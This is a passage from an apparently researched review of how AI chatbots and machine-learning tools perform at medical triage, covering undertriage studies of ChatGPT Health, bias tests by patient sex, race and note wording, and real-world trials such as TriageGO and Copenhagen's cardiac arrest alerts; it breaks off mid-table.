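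Those 64 prompts covered only two illnesses, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis, in which a lack of insulin makes the blood dangerously acidic. When a reviewer objected to the small number of emergencies, the team tested four textbook ones as well. The supplement to *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* gives the misses for each illness:

| Emergency | Undertriaged, with test results | Undertriaged, symptoms only |
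|---|---|---|
| Asthma attack | 13 of 16 | 15 of 16 |
| Diabetic ketoacidosis | 5 of 16 | 0 of 16 |
| Stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis, torn aorta | 0 of 64 | 0 of 64 |

Pooling all six illnesses would give a miss rate of 17% instead of 52%. Neither number estimates how often ChatGPT Health misses real emergencies, since both depend on the mix of illnesses. Mount Sinai's press release, *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026), says the tool undertriaged more than half of the cases needing emergency care but does not mention that these cases covered two illnesses.

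The asthma case is still worrying. A 36-year-old had been wheezing for 12 hours and had used a rescue inhaler four times with only partial relief. In the version with test results, the patient's carbon dioxide was slightly high, which can mean someone with asthma is getting too tired to breathe. In its explanation, ChatGPT Health identified this as an early warning sign but recommended C because the patient could still speak in full sentences.

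Reassuring details also affected whether ChatGPT Health showed a banner with the number of a crisis line. For a 27-year-old who had thought about taking a lot of pills, the banner appeared in all 16 variants without test results and in none of the 16 that added normal blood tests, although normal blood tests don't make suicide less likely. The team then tried more scenarios involving suicidal thoughts. All seven were written with and without test results, and the banner never appeared for 10 of the resulting 14 vignettes.

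### Criticisms of the study, and the replies

Most criticism concerns the prompt, which required ChatGPT Health to rely only on the message and to pick one letter, even if it would normally ask a question first. One of the journal's reviewers doubted that real patients would write anything like this and suggested letting the chatbot answer freely. According to Pulse, a British magazine for GPs, an OpenAI spokesperson said that the study did not reflect how people typically use the product, and that OpenAI keeps updating the model.

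Ramaswamy replied to the reviewers that a fixed prompt was necessary to isolate the effect of each detail. He also argued that complete, well-organised cases give a chatbot the best conditions it will ever get, so it was unlikely to perform better with real patients. He addressed whether people would use a chatbot in an emergency at all by pointing out that the product is available day and night and doesn't refuse questions about emergencies.

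Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, tested the complaint about the prompt. They gave the baseline versions of the same 60 vignettes to six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Some prompts kept the original wording, and others presented the same facts as a patient might put them. The models answered either with a letter or in ordinary prose, which two other language-model runs then converted into a letter.

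| Wording and form of answer | Undertriage in the four emergency vignettes | Acceptable answers, all 60 vignettes |
|---|---|---|
| Original wording, letter | 17% | 82% |
| Original wording, prose | 35% | 81% |
| Patient's wording, letter | 21% | 84% |
| Patient's wording, prose | 50% | 79% |

The same models therefore missed between 17% and 50% of the same emergencies, depending on how the researchers asked and scored the question. All the misses in prose answers were scored as C, "within 24 to 48 hours", but much of the advice in those answers was to see a doctor that day and to go to the emergency department if symptoms got worse or a home test was abnormal. The scale has no letter for "today", so the judges had to score advice to see a doctor within hours as either C or "emergency department now", and they usually chose C.

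Requiring a model to answer with a letter can also make its triage look worse. In an earlier experiment with a different asthma case, Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended emergency care in 25 of 25 prose answers and 0 of 25 letter answers, while two Claude models recommended it every time in both formats. Fraile Navarro and colleagues first concluded that natural conversation restores triage performance, but withdrew that claim after the larger experiment.

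The reference standard is also in doubt. A doctor who reviewed some of the answers without knowing how the judges had scored them thought C was right for the asthma patient. The asthma case accounts for 28 of ChatGPT Health's 33 misses, so if this doctor is right, ChatGPT Health undertriaged 5 of 32 emergency prompts instead of 33 of 64. One doctor's opinion doesn't outweigh that of three who agreed on the basis of guidelines, but the undertriage rate depends heavily on how the asthma case is classified.

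These results do not rule out a problem with ChatGPT Health, which Fraile Navarro and colleagues could not test because it was unavailable in Australia. When Ramaswamy and colleagues tested it, it ran on a smaller model, GPT-5 mini, and answered C for the asthma patient in 28 of 32 variants. On the baseline variants alone, it undertriaged one of the four emergencies and gave an acceptable answer to 80% of all the vignettes, about the same as the six larger models.

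### The same cases given to OpenEvidence

OpenEvidence is an AI tool for doctors that searches the medical literature before it answers. In *OpenEvidence errs on the safe side in a structured test*, Jia, Omar and colleagues (2026) gave it the same 960 prompts. It undertriaged 12.5% of the emergencies and overtriaged 68% of the patients who could have stayed at home, close to ChatGPT Health's 65%. A greater tendency to send everyone to a doctor therefore can't fully explain why OpenEvidence missed a smaller share of emergencies than ChatGPT Health.

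With test results, OpenEvidence's undertriage of emergencies fell from 25% to zero. ChatGPT Health's undertriage was slightly higher with results (56% against 47%), but the difference could be due to chance. All the emergencies were cases of asthma or ketoacidosis, so the comparison shows that the two products handle those illnesses differently, but it shows little about emergencies in general. OpenEvidence also refused to choose a level for 65 prompts, all about mild problems without test results. Two members of the ChatGPT Health team, Mahmud Omar and Eyal Klang, also worked on this study, so it is not a fully independent check on the vignettes.

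### Psychiatric emergencies and the position of the cut-off

Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues (2026), in *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots*, found almost the reverse of the ChatGPT Health pattern. They used 112 psychiatric vignettes in 28 sets of four, with each set presenting the same kind of problem at four levels of urgency, from routine to emergency. The chatbots undertriaged 23 of 415 emergencies (5.5%). But when patients needed an assessment within a week, the chatbots usually recommended faster care and were right only 20% of the time, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

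| Agreed urgency | ChatGPT Health, correct | 15 chatbots on psychiatric cases, correct |
|---|---|---|
| Home or routine care | 35% | 46% |
| Next few weeks (psychiatric cases: within a week) | 93% | 20% |
| Within 24 to 48 hours | 77% | 52% |
| Now | 48% | 94% |

The 15 chatbots ranked the patients in similar orders and differed mainly in where they set the cut-offs between triage levels. Those that missed fewer emergencies overtriaged more of the other patients, as usually happens when a cut-off moves. When Weilnhammer and colleagues used a fixed rule to shift each chatbot's levels, accuracy improved and no more emergencies were missed, but they tested this only on reworded versions of the same cases.

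In the 23 missed emergencies, the chatbots often detected that the patient was getting much worse or could no longer keep safe, but they chose a less urgent level because the message mentioned no suicidal intent or violence. ChatGPT Health similarly treated the absence of a familiar danger sign as reassurance in the asthma case. The chatbots reported high confidence in all 23 wrong answers, so a service could not have caught the misses by checking only the answers a chatbot was unsure of.

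Clinicians also found these cases hard. Fifty of them rated the vignettes, and two clinicians who read the same one agreed 63% of the time. The chatbots missed 8.1% of the vignettes that at least three quarters of the clinicians considered emergencies. The rate could be much higher for people in a crisis. A language model wrote the messages, which were typically over 500 words long and contained every fact needed for the right decision, and someone who is confused or paranoid is unlikely to write a message like that.

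More recent models still differ from one another. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, published in November 2026, tested three of them on patients' questions about breathing problems. In the high-risk cases, ChatGPT-5.5 undertriaged in 4 of 50 responses, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 8, and Grok 4.1 in 11.

### When people do the asking

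In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean and colleagues (2026) let participants decide what the chatbot would read, whereas researchers decided this in all of the experiments above. They gave 1,298 participants descriptions of medical problems, drawn from a set of ten, and asked what might be wrong and what kind of care to seek. They randomly assigned participants to GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group that could use any source.

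| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| Models given the full description | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the same models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

People who used a chatbot did no better than the control group on either measure. In *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM*, Ranji, a physician at the University of California, San Francisco, attributes this to both the users and the models. Users left out important information or misread the reply, and models focused on a single term or answered similar descriptions differently. For example, two participants described the same kind of brain haemorrhage in similar words, but the model told one to lie down in a dark room and the other to get emergency care.

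In the dispute about ChatGPT Health, Fraile Navarro and colleagues argue that a single message is an unfair test because a chatbot can ask questions. In their experiment, 37% of the prose answers included at least one question. Bean's participants could hold a conversation with the model, and the result was still worse than when the model read the full case. This supports Ramaswamy's view that tidy vignettes overstate how well a chatbot performs.

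It supports that view only for models from 2024, though, and newer ones may ask better questions. The participants were also healthy people acting out a description. Stopping early did not put their health at risk, and if the chatbot asked about something not in the description, they had no symptom to check. A sick person might persist longer, or might be too ill to type much.

### Changing the patient's sex or race

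A paired-edit test doesn't require agreement on the correct triage level. If a model assigns level 3 to a woman and level 2 to a man whose case is otherwise identical, it has treated them differently, whichever level is correct.

*EQUITRIAGE* (2026) swapped the sex of patients in emergency department records and asked five models for an ESI level. With all five, the level changed in more than the 5% of pairs the researchers had allowed for random variation. With DeepSeek-V3.1 it changed in 12.0% of pairs, and the woman got the less urgent level about twice as often as the man. So the woman was rated less urgent in roughly 8% of all pairs and the man in roughly 4%, a net disadvantage for women of about four percentage points.

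Nemotron-3-Super changed its answer in 43.8% of pairs, but with only a slight tendency against men. A model that changes its answer this often might well give different levels for the same record if run twice, so most of these changes are probably due to instability and not to the patient's sex. Running the model several times and taking the most common answer would reduce the instability, but it would not remove a consistent preference like DeepSeek's.

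In a much larger study, *Socio-Demographic Biases in Medical Decision-Making by Large Language Models*, Omar, Soffer and colleagues gave nine models 1,000 emergency department cases, each with and without labels for race, income, housing, sexuality and gender identity, and collected over 1.7 million answers. The models more often recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or a mental health assessment when the patient was labeled Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+. So an effect of race isn't necessarily undertriage. Unneeded procedures and psychiatric assessments are also harms, but they differ from the harm of making a patient with a heart attack wait too long.

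Other results are mixed. Lee and colleagues used paired edits and found differences between the sexes that were most pronounced in certain racial groups. They extended the work in *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias*. An older test of GPT-4, *The Accuracy and Potential Racial and Ethnic Biases of GPT-4*, added "Black" or "White" to 45 vignettes and found no difference by race. With so few cases, it could have detected only a large effect.

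ChatGPT Health undertriaged Black patients in 19 of 112 prompts and White patients in 16 of 112. Ramaswamy and colleagues calculate that the true difference could lie between 8 percentage points in favour of Black patients and 14 points against them. Their abstract correctly states that race had no significant effect, but this interval is too wide to support the claim in their discussion that the tool is resistant to such biases.

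### Labels and stigmatising notes

In *Outcome-grounded effect of clinically stigmatizing information on large language model emergency triage prioritization* (2026), Jarrett and colleagues tied their paired edits to real patients' later outcomes. Using emergency department records from Stanford and from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, they matched patients who later deteriorated with patients who had seemed equally ill on arrival but did not. Three open-source models chose which patient in each pair should be seen first. According to UT Southwestern's *Artificial intelligence-enabled triage tools may reflect human biases* (2026), each model picked the patient who later deteriorated in well over half of the pairs.

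The researchers then added one detail to that patient's record and counted how often the model switched to the other patient. They tested 18 kinds of detail in 221,556 comparisons. Alexander (2026), in *Scientists tested AI tools that help ERs decide who goes first*, reports that describing the patient as a frequent visitor reversed up to 9.4% of choices, and adding a history of psychiatric emergencies reversed up to 9.5%. The frequent-visitor label had a harmful effect in every model and at both hospitals. Race, language and insurance had no consistent harmful effect.

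These figures come from the worst combinations of model and hospital, and they measure how strongly a label can influence a choice, not how many more patients a hospital would undertriage. Because the researchers attached the label to the patient who got worse, any loss of priority counted as harm. In a real waiting room, some frequent visitors deteriorate and others don't, so the same tendency would sometimes move the right patient up the queue. Whether it did more harm than good would depend on how often frequent visitors deteriorate.

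Stigmatising phrasing worsened triage more than neutral phrasing did in every comparison, by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points. But the paired phrases don't always describe the same clinical facts. One pair contrasted "opioid use disorder, on maintenance therapy" with "active IV drug use, heroin, last use today". The second phrase is more stigmatising, but it also describes a patient who has injected heroin within hours. If anything, that patient is at greater immediate risk, which makes a loss of priority more troubling. Still, the comparison can't separate the effect of the tone from the effect of the facts.

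Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intolerance*, wrote notes about patients with sickle cell disease, obesity, cirrhosis and fibromyalgia, then replaced neutral phrases with stigmatising ones while keeping vital signs and test results the same. For example, "Still has 10/10 pain" became "is insisting that his pain is 'still a 10'". All nine models recommended less intensive treatment after reading the stigmatising notes. A single altered sentence was enough to change decisions, and more such sentences had a larger effect. Phrases that cast doubt on the patient's symptoms reduced the recommended treatment most.

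Huang and colleagues also tested remedies. Letting a model reason longer before answering reduced the effect but did not remove it. Asking the model to first rewrite the note in neutral language worked less well, apparently because models are bad at identifying the phrases that influence them.

This experiment measured treatment decisions, not urgency. For knee pain, for example, the scoring treated the most intensive option, a scan plus a referral to a surgeon, as the best care. A model that recommended only one of the two after reading a stigmatising note was inconsistent, but it may not have been wrong. The experiment shows that a doctor's phrasing can change a model's decision, and a triage model that reads old notes could be influenced in the same way.

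### How patients word their messages

Patients also choose their own words, and some, like the undertriaged callers in Copenhagen, play their symptoms down. In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina and colleagues (2025) edited patients' messages to add typos, extra spaces, hesitant phrases or dramatic language while keeping the medical content. The edits made the models, which included GPT-4, about 7% to 9% more likely to tell patients to manage at home. Colourful and dramatic language had the largest effect, so describing symptoms more forcefully did not reliably get a patient faster care.

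A change in a model's advice is harder to judge when it is caused by hesitant wording than when it is caused by typos. A typo isn't evidence about whether a patient's arm is weak, so a model that changes its advice because of one has made a mistake. But "I think my arm might be a bit weak" expresses real doubt, and a nurse might reasonably treat it as weaker evidence of a stroke than a flat statement, so a change in the model's advice might be a mistake or might be sensible.

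Rewriting a case in a patient's own words does not necessarily make models' answers worse. In the experiment by Fraile Navarro and colleagues, models that answered with a letter did slightly better with the patient's wording than with the original (84% acceptable answers against 82%). However, the rewrites were fluent and complete, and a doctor had replaced eight of them, four because they had softened the signs of urgency. The result therefore provides little evidence about messages that are vague or leave things out. Basu argues that triage systems fail on exactly these messages, and gives the example of a woman who says only that she feels "just off".

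Messages can also include other people's opinions. In the ChatGPT Health study, adding a misleading opinion to borderline cases raised the share of shifted answers from 3.3% to 13.3%. The added statements included false alarms as well as false reassurance, although the abstract describes the effect as what happens when family or friends make light of symptoms. Of all 40 shifts, only 21 were towards less urgent care. Of the 32 shifts that followed an added statement, 30 stayed within the range that the doctors had accepted.

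In cases with one right answer, undertriage was slightly less common with a misleading opinion (13.4%) than without one (17.9%), though the difference could be due to chance. The opinions had no effect on OpenEvidence's answers. The evidence that a relative's reassurance leads chatbots to miss emergencies is therefore weaker than the much-quoted odds ratio of 11.7 suggests.

### Why some studies find effects of race and others only of wording

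The studies differ in their models, in what they count as an error and in how easily their cases can change.

| Study | Models | Judged against | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ramaswamy and colleagues | ChatGPT Health | Three doctors' agreed answers | No clear effect of race or sex; opinions moved borderline cases |
| *EQUITRIAGE* | Five general models | The same record with the other sex | Effects of sex that differ by model |
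| Omar and colleagues | Nine general models | The same case without a label, and doctors | Effects of race and other labels, often towards more care |
| Guerra-Adames and colleagues | A model trained on nurses' levels | The same record with the other sex | Slightly less urgent levels for women |
| Jarrett and colleagues | Three open-source models | Which patient later deteriorated | Effects of labels and wording; none consistent for race |
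| Huang and colleagues | Nine general models | The same note in neutral words | Large effects of wording, small ones of race and sex |

A paired edit can change an answer only if the case is close to a cut-off. Suppose a model scores urgency from 0 to 100, sends everyone above 60 to the emergency department, and takes off 3 points when the patient is Black. The deduction doesn't change the decision for a patient who would otherwise score 90 or 30. This bias lowers every Black patient's score, but it changes the decision only for those who would otherwise score between 60 and 63.

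Most of the emergency vignettes were far from ChatGPT Health's cut-off for sending a patient to the emergency department. It sent every patient with a textbook emergency there and almost nobody with asthma. The exception was the vignette of ketoacidosis with test results, where it undertriaged 4 of 8 Black patients and 1 of 8 White patients. That gap accounts for the entire difference in the study between 19 misses for Black patients and 16 for White patients. With eight patients in each group, it could easily be chance. But because the other emergencies were far from the cut-off, the study had only one emergency vignette in which a racial bias could readily have shown up.

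The pairs that Jarrett and colleagues used are much more sensitive, because when two patients look equally ill, a small influence can change which one the model chooses. Their failure to find a consistent effect of race is therefore better evidence against such an effect than the same failure in the ChatGPT Health study. However, there would also be no consistent effect if race shifted different models' choices in opposite directions, as sex did in EQUITRIAGE, and patients of one race would still be worse off under each model.

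Edits to wording are often bigger than edits to race. Huang and colleagues changed up to 21 phrases in a note, while a change of race altered a word or two. Wording can also carry medical information, as "last use today" does, so a change in a model's output may be justified. The racial edit was also weak in the ChatGPT Health prompts, which described Black patients as Black but never mentioned that a patient was White, so the comparison was between Black patients and patients of unstated race.

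Training probably matters too. Huang and colleagues suggest that developers have made current models more careful about explicit mentions of race and sex than about tone. That would fit their results and those of Jarrett and colleagues, but not EQUITRIAGE, in which general models reacted to the patient's sex alone. Further training can bring an effect back, as it probably did in the Bordeaux model, so a hospital that adapts a general model to its own past decisions can't assume that earlier tests for bias still apply.

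### Scoring one proxy against another

Many of these experiments score models against a proxy for urgency. *Can LLMs Rank?* (2026) has models compare pairs of emergency patients, much as Jarrett and colleagues did, and uses records from the same Boston hospital. But its correct answer is the patient the triage nurse gave the more urgent ESI level, so a model loses a point when it corrects a nurse's mistake.

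The same applies to the accuracy figures in EQUITRIAGE. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, matched the recorded level 44% of the time. It gave level 1 to only 1.6% of patients, although 16.8% had that level on record, and it rated most of the other recorded level 1 patients at level 2. It consistently disagreed with human triage, which would be dangerous if those patients needed a breathing tube within minutes. The agreement score can't show how many did.

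Language models often also supply the reference standard. GPT-5.4 wrote the psychiatric vignettes and was one of the 15 chatbots tested on them, though a psychiatrist checked every case and 50 clinicians rated the cases independently. In the study by Fraile Navarro and colleagues, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 converted prose answers into letters and were also among the models tested. The two models' judgments differed on 11.5% of the answers to patient-style messages, more than most of the differences in accuracy between formats.

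Scoring models by fixed rules takes even less work. Cortico's *MedSafe-Dx v0.3*, a company's benchmark for when a model should escalate a case, does this for 20 models on 900 cases. Claude Opus 5.5 came first with 73.5 points, and Llama 3.1 8B came last with −116.6, which is worse than escalating every patient. To check the rules, Cortico had 250 new cases reviewed blind. The rules failed three of the criteria it had set in advance, mostly on one group of cases. Cortico excluded that group and repeated the check with another 250 new cases, and the rules passed five of six criteria. The exclusion made the benchmark more reliable, but it no longer tests models on the kind of case where its rules and the reviewers disagreed most.

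## Trials and before-and-after studies of AI triage in real services

A good score on written cases or old records doesn't show that a tool will help patients. Staff may ignore its advice, and patients it rates as less urgent may come to harm after they go home. Researchers have tested few tools in live use. *Real-World Implementation and Evaluation of AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support in Emergency Medicine* (Saleem, Zare Bidoki and colleagues, 2026) reviews 20 evaluations of AI tools of all kinds for emergency departments. Only eight included a live or prospective test, and seven relied entirely on past records.

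### TriageGO in three US emergency departments

The most detailed results from everyday use come from three emergency departments in the northeastern United States, which introduced TriageGO at different times between May 2021 and April 2023. In *Impact of Artificial Intelligence–Based Triage Decision Support on Emergency Department Care* (2025), Taylor and colleagues compared the 180 days before and after its introduction at each site. Hinson (2023), one of the tool's developers, writes that Johns Hopkins had already been using it in place of the ESI since 2017.

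The model's proxy targets were critical care, emergency surgery and hospital admission. The nurse saw the model's recommended triage level, recorded whether they agreed, and assigned a level of their own (*What if AI ran ER triage?*, 2025).

Levin and colleagues report the distribution of triage levels at the same three sites. The figures for levels 1 and 2 are the remainder after subtracting the other levels.

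| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Visits | 83,404 | 91,244 |
| Levels 1 and 2 | 22,769 (27.3%) | 22,721 (24.9%) |
| Level 3 | 40,701 (48.8%) | 36,223 (39.7%) |
| Levels 4 and 5 | 19,934 (23.9%) | 32,300 (35.4%) |
| Median time in the department | 311 minutes | 292 minutes |

With the tool, nurses rated a larger share of the patients who later needed critical care as highly urgent. They didn't put more patients at levels 1 and 2 overall, so the improvement can't have come simply from lowering the cut-off. If the two periods were otherwise comparable, nurses had become better at telling critically ill patients from the rest.

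Patients also moved through the departments faster. After adjusting for other differences between the periods, Levin and colleagues attribute about 16 of the 19 minutes saved to the tool. Critically ill patients reached critical care more than two hours sooner.

Chest pain became more common among patients at levels 4 and 5, while shortness of breath became more common at levels 1 and 2. The change for chest pain may well be right, since most chest pain is not a heart attack. But the model counts a procedure as emergency surgery only if it takes place in an operating room, and doctors usually open a blocked artery in a catheterisation laboratory. A heart attack patient who has that procedure and recovers on an ordinary ward would therefore count only as an admission, and a predicted admission alone can't raise anyone above level 3. The tool may not suggest level 2 for such a patient, though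 the nurse can still choose it.

Taylor and colleagues did not follow patients after they left emergency care. About 12,400 more patients were assigned to levels 4 and 5 after the tool was introduced. If one in a thousand of these had a serious illness that became obvious only at home, the study would have missed about 12 people.

### What else changed at the three hospitals

In a before-and-after study, any other change between the two periods can look like an effect of the tool. At the first hospital to introduce TriageGO, the before period ran from about November 2020 to May 2021, and the after period from May to November. At the last hospital to introduce it, the before period ran from October 2022 to April 2023. Both hospitals therefore compared a winter with a summer, and the first winter included a severe wave of COVID-19.

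Season could explain part of the results. Emergency departments see more respiratory illness in winter, and a critically ill patient may wait hours for an intensive care bed even if the nurse recognises the danger quickly. Some of the two hours saved could therefore reflect emptier wards in summer. There is less reason to think summer would make nurses better at recognising critical illness, although a different mix of illnesses could have made the remaining cases easier to spot.

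Several researchers who wrote the papers on these hospitals worked for Beckman Coulter Diagnostics or its parent company, Danaher, which sells the tool.

Hinson, Levin and colleagues (2025) described how the tool affected different groups of patients at these hospitals in a separate letter, *Enhancing Emergency Department Triage Equity With Artificial Intelligence*. Ashour, Sami and colleagues (2026) included the letter in their review of 27 studies of digital triage, *Technological Integration in Triage With AI and Machine Learning*. They read the letter as suggesting that nurses missed fewer high-risk patients from historically underserved groups, but rated its risk of bias as serious because the study had no comparison group and other things could have changed over time.

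Ashour and colleagues then used the limited data on subgroups, largely from that letter, to project how many missed critical illnesses AI triage might prevent per 10,000 visits in each group, assuming that 2.5% of patients in each group were critically ill. The projections favour some racial and ethnic minorities and people with limited English, but they rest on the same before-and-after results plus added assumptions, so they are not separate evidence. No hospital has observed the projected reductions.

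### The Copenhagen cardiac arrest trial

A randomised trial avoids seasonal bias because both groups of patients arrive in the same months. Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, ran one at Copenhagen's emergency number from September 2018 to December 2019. The software transcribed each call as it happened and recalculated the probability of a cardiac arrest every second. When the probability passed a threshold, a computer randomly determined whether the dispatcher would see an alert.

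The proxy target was a cardiac arrest later confirmed in the Danish national registry. This is about as close to true urgency as a recorded outcome can be, and a patient could be in the registry even if the dispatcher had not recognised the arrest. On all the calls that the software processed, which included 1,110 arrests, it compared with the dispatchers as follows:

| | Dispatchers | Software |
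|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 77.5% | 85.0% |
| Specificity | 99.6% | 97.4% |
| Share of alarms that were correct | 55.8% | 17.8% |

The software detected more cardiac arrests than dispatchers did, but showing them its alerts made no clear difference. Dispatchers recognised 296 of 318 arrests (93.1%) when they saw the alert and 304 of 336 (90.5%) when they didn't (P = 0.15). The software raised its alert about 20 seconds before dispatchers recognised the arrest, yet they took about 1.7 minutes to recognise it in both groups. They began instructions for chest compressions in 65% of calls with a visible alert and 62% of the others.

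The alerts may still have helped. Dispatchers missed 6.9% of cardiac arrests with the alert and 9.5% without it, so the alert might have prevented about a quarter of the misses, or the difference might be due to chance. A rough 95% interval for the change in recognition runs from 2 percentage points worse to 7 points better. Blomberg and colleagues had planned the trial to detect a gain of 10 points, but dispatchers in the control group already recognised 90.5% of arrests, so even perfect recognition would have been a gain of only 9.5 points.

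Little room for improvement remained because the trial included only calls that the software had flagged. In most of these, something in the conversation had probably alerted the dispatcher too. The trial excluded the 15% of arrests that the software missed, so it could not have detected whether dispatchers relaxed when no alert appeared and missed more of those patients as a result.

Blomberg and colleagues recorded the age and sex of most patients and who was calling, but they report recognition rates only for all patients together. The accuracy figures are now mainly of historical interest because speech recognition and language models have improved so much. The difficulty of getting staff to act on an alert is more likely to remain.

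### From cardiac arrest to stroke

Researchers in Copenhagen next applied the same approach to stroke, which is harder to recognise by telephone. In *A retrospective study on machine learning-assisted stroke recognition for medical helpline calls*, Wenstrup, Havtorn and colleagues (2023) transcribed recorded calls and trained a model to classify each as a stroke or not. Some of the team were from Corti, whose software now analyses Seattle's 911 medical calls.

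The scoping review *Methods for improving the identification of acute stroke during ambulance calls* gives the call-takers' sensitivity as 52.7% and the model's as 63.0%. The share of suspected strokes that were real was 17.1% for call-takers and 24.9% for the model. For every 1,000 strokes, those percentages imply:

| | Call-takers | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Strokes caught | 527 | 630 |
| Strokes missed | 473 | 370 |
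| False alarms | about 2,550 | about 1,900 |

Unlike the cardiac arrest software, this model did better than call-takers on both kinds of error, so it must have made better use of the words in the call. It still missed more than a third of strokes. Because the model worked on recordings, the study also can't show whether call-takers would have acted on its advice.

An earlier projection for Copenhagen assumed that they would. In *Artificial intelligence in Emergency Medical Services dispatching*, Scholz, Collatz-Christensen and colleagues (2022) started from the view that such software can increase recognition of cardiac arrest by 16%, although the trial in the same city had found no clear increase in recognition by dispatchers. The scoping review reports their estimate for stroke as a 61% increase in detection and a 5% increase in the use of clot-dissolving drugs. Copenhagen's dispatchers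 already detected 66.2% of strokes, so a 61% increase would bring detection above 100%. The estimate must therefore refer to some smaller group of patients or be a mistake.

Work on stroke calls has since spread to Norway. *Stroke detection in medical emergency calls* (Iversen, Ihle-Hansen and colleagues, 2026) reports an exploratory evaluation of an AI model, which was also retrospective.

### Why staff follow advice or ignore it

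Dispatchers in the Copenhagen trial had good reason to be sceptical of each alert, because about four in five were false. If they had followed every alert, they would have recognised 54 more cardiac arrests and sent 1,519 more ambulances with lights and sirens, or 28 for each extra arrest. The extra dispatches might be justified for a condition that kills within minutes, and they would have raised the total number of lights-and-sirens dispatches by only 2.7%.

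*What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* points out that the software also gave no reason for its alerts. A dispatcher who had just heard that the patient was breathing couldn't tell whether the software had picked up something else or had misheard. TriageGO gives reasons, but Saleem and colleagues warn that a plausible explanation can make clinicians more confident in a prediction whether or not the prediction is correct. They also cite a study of 12 emergency departments in which less experienced clinicians found it harder to interpret a model's output.

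At the TriageGO hospitals, nurses who usually agreed with the tool generally did better than the tool alone, while nurses who often disagreed did worse than the tool alone. These results could mean that nurses should agree more often. They also fit Taylor and colleagues' suggestion that the first group may simply have been better nurses, who would have chosen similar levels without advice and knew when to depart from it. Showing the recommendation for a random half of each nurse's patients would help to separate the two explanations.

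In a study by Nover and colleagues (2025), summarised by epocrates, nurses at several emergency departments predicted during triage which patients the hospital would admit. The nurses identified 64.8% of the patients who were later admitted, and a machine learning model identified 70.8%. Adding the nurses' predictions to the model did not improve it. But admission is not the same as urgency. If the model already predicts that a patient will be admitted, a nurse who notices the patient turning grey may not improve that prediction, but could still be right to move the patient to the front of the queue.

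One memorable case can also change how much staff trust a tool. TechTarget reports an incident at UMass Memorial Health in Massachusetts, which uses KATE, the model trained on triage levels that clinicians had corrected. A patient had a seizure about 20 minutes after a nurse had apparently not followed KATE's advice. The nurse concluded that KATE must have detected something, and perhaps it had. But staff are less likely to talk about a patient whom the tool rated as urgent and who then waited three hours and stayed well. The hospital would need to count both kinds of cases to know whether KATE's advice deserved more trust.

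### What an area under the curve leaves open

Most evidence for AI triage comes from measuring how well a model ranks patients. Ashour and colleagues' review pooled four studies of models that predict critical illness in adult emergency patients and found an average C-statistic (area under the curve) of 0.874. In all four studies the model ranked patients better than conventional triage did, with a C-statistic 0.065 to 0.120 higher.

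The studies behind the average differ greatly, and the researchers expect a model in a new setting to score between 0.80 and 0.92. They rated only one of the 14 prediction model studies in the whole review as having a low risk of bias. The review's only randomised trial tested telephone triage in general practice, not AI.

Even a precise figure of 0.874 would not say how many urgent patients a service misses. The area under the curve averages over every possible cut-off, whereas a service has to choose one. To see the effect, suppose that the model's scores follow a bell curve among critically ill patients and another of the same width among everyone else. An area of 0.874 then puts the centres of the two curves 1.62 standard deviations apart, and

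miss rate = Φ(z − 1.62),

where z is the cut-off, measured in standard deviations above the average score of patients who are not critically ill, and Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. If 500 of every 10,000 patients are critically ill, the same model could produce any of these results:

| False alarms among the other 9,500 | Critically ill patients missed | Miss rate |
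|---|---|---|
| 475 (5%) | 255 | 51% |
| 950 (10%) | 184 | 37% |
| 1,900 (20%) | 109 | 22% |
| 2,850 (30%) | 68 | 14% |
| 4,750 (50%) | 26 | 5% |

If a crowded department can treat only 5% of these other patients as emergencies, a model whose published score looks excellent would miss half of the critically ill ones.

A high average can also hide a kind of patient whom the model can't recognise at all. Suppose that one in ten critically ill patients has symptoms that the model ranks no better than chance, with an area of 0.5. If the area for the other nine in ten is 0.916, the overall figure is

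0.9 × 0.916 + 0.1 × 0.5 ≈ 0.874.

Raising the cut-off to reduce false alarms would then harm this tenth of patients most. At a cut-off that flags 5% of patients who are not critically ill, the model might catch only about 5% of this tenth.

### Symptom checkers in primary care

Primary care has even less evidence on models trained on outcomes. Alamoudi, Gai and colleagues (2026), in *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, searched for prospective studies with real patients and found four. All four tools followed fixed rules or decision trees, with no machine learning, so the studies provide little evidence about the chatbots tested on written cases.

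These studies show that a summary figure can easily hide undertriage. In a Finnish study of 877 patients, the tool rated 17.2% as less urgent than a nurse did, but the researchers counted most of these lower ratings as safe and so reported "safe" advice for 97.6% of patients. A Canadian study reported a sensitivity of 100% for emergencies, but it included only ten, so the true figure could be as low as 69%.

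Three of the studies used a clinician's triage decision as the reference standard. The fourth, from the United States, checked whether patients went to an emergency department within 48 hours. That measure is partly circular, because a tool that tells patients to stay at home makes some of them less likely to go.

Three of the four studies had recorded age and sex, but none compared accuracy between groups of patients or followed patients over time to look for harm. The viewpoint article *AI Triage in Primary Care* says that researchers in the wider literature also rarely report the miss rate in each subgroup, although they often report a high area under the curve.

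### Whether these studies could find a group that is still missed

TriageGO probably did help nurses find some critically ill patients whom they would otherwise have missed, and the Danish stroke model found strokes that call-takers had overlooked. Neither result rules out that a particular group is still missed, or is missed more often than before. For example, suppose that 1,000 critically ill patients visit a hospital before it adopts a tool and another 1,000 afterwards:

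| | Missed before | Missed after |
|---|---|---|
| 900 patients with typical symptoms | 220 (24%) | 160 (18%) |
| 100 patients with unusual symptoms | 30 (30%) | 40 (40%) |
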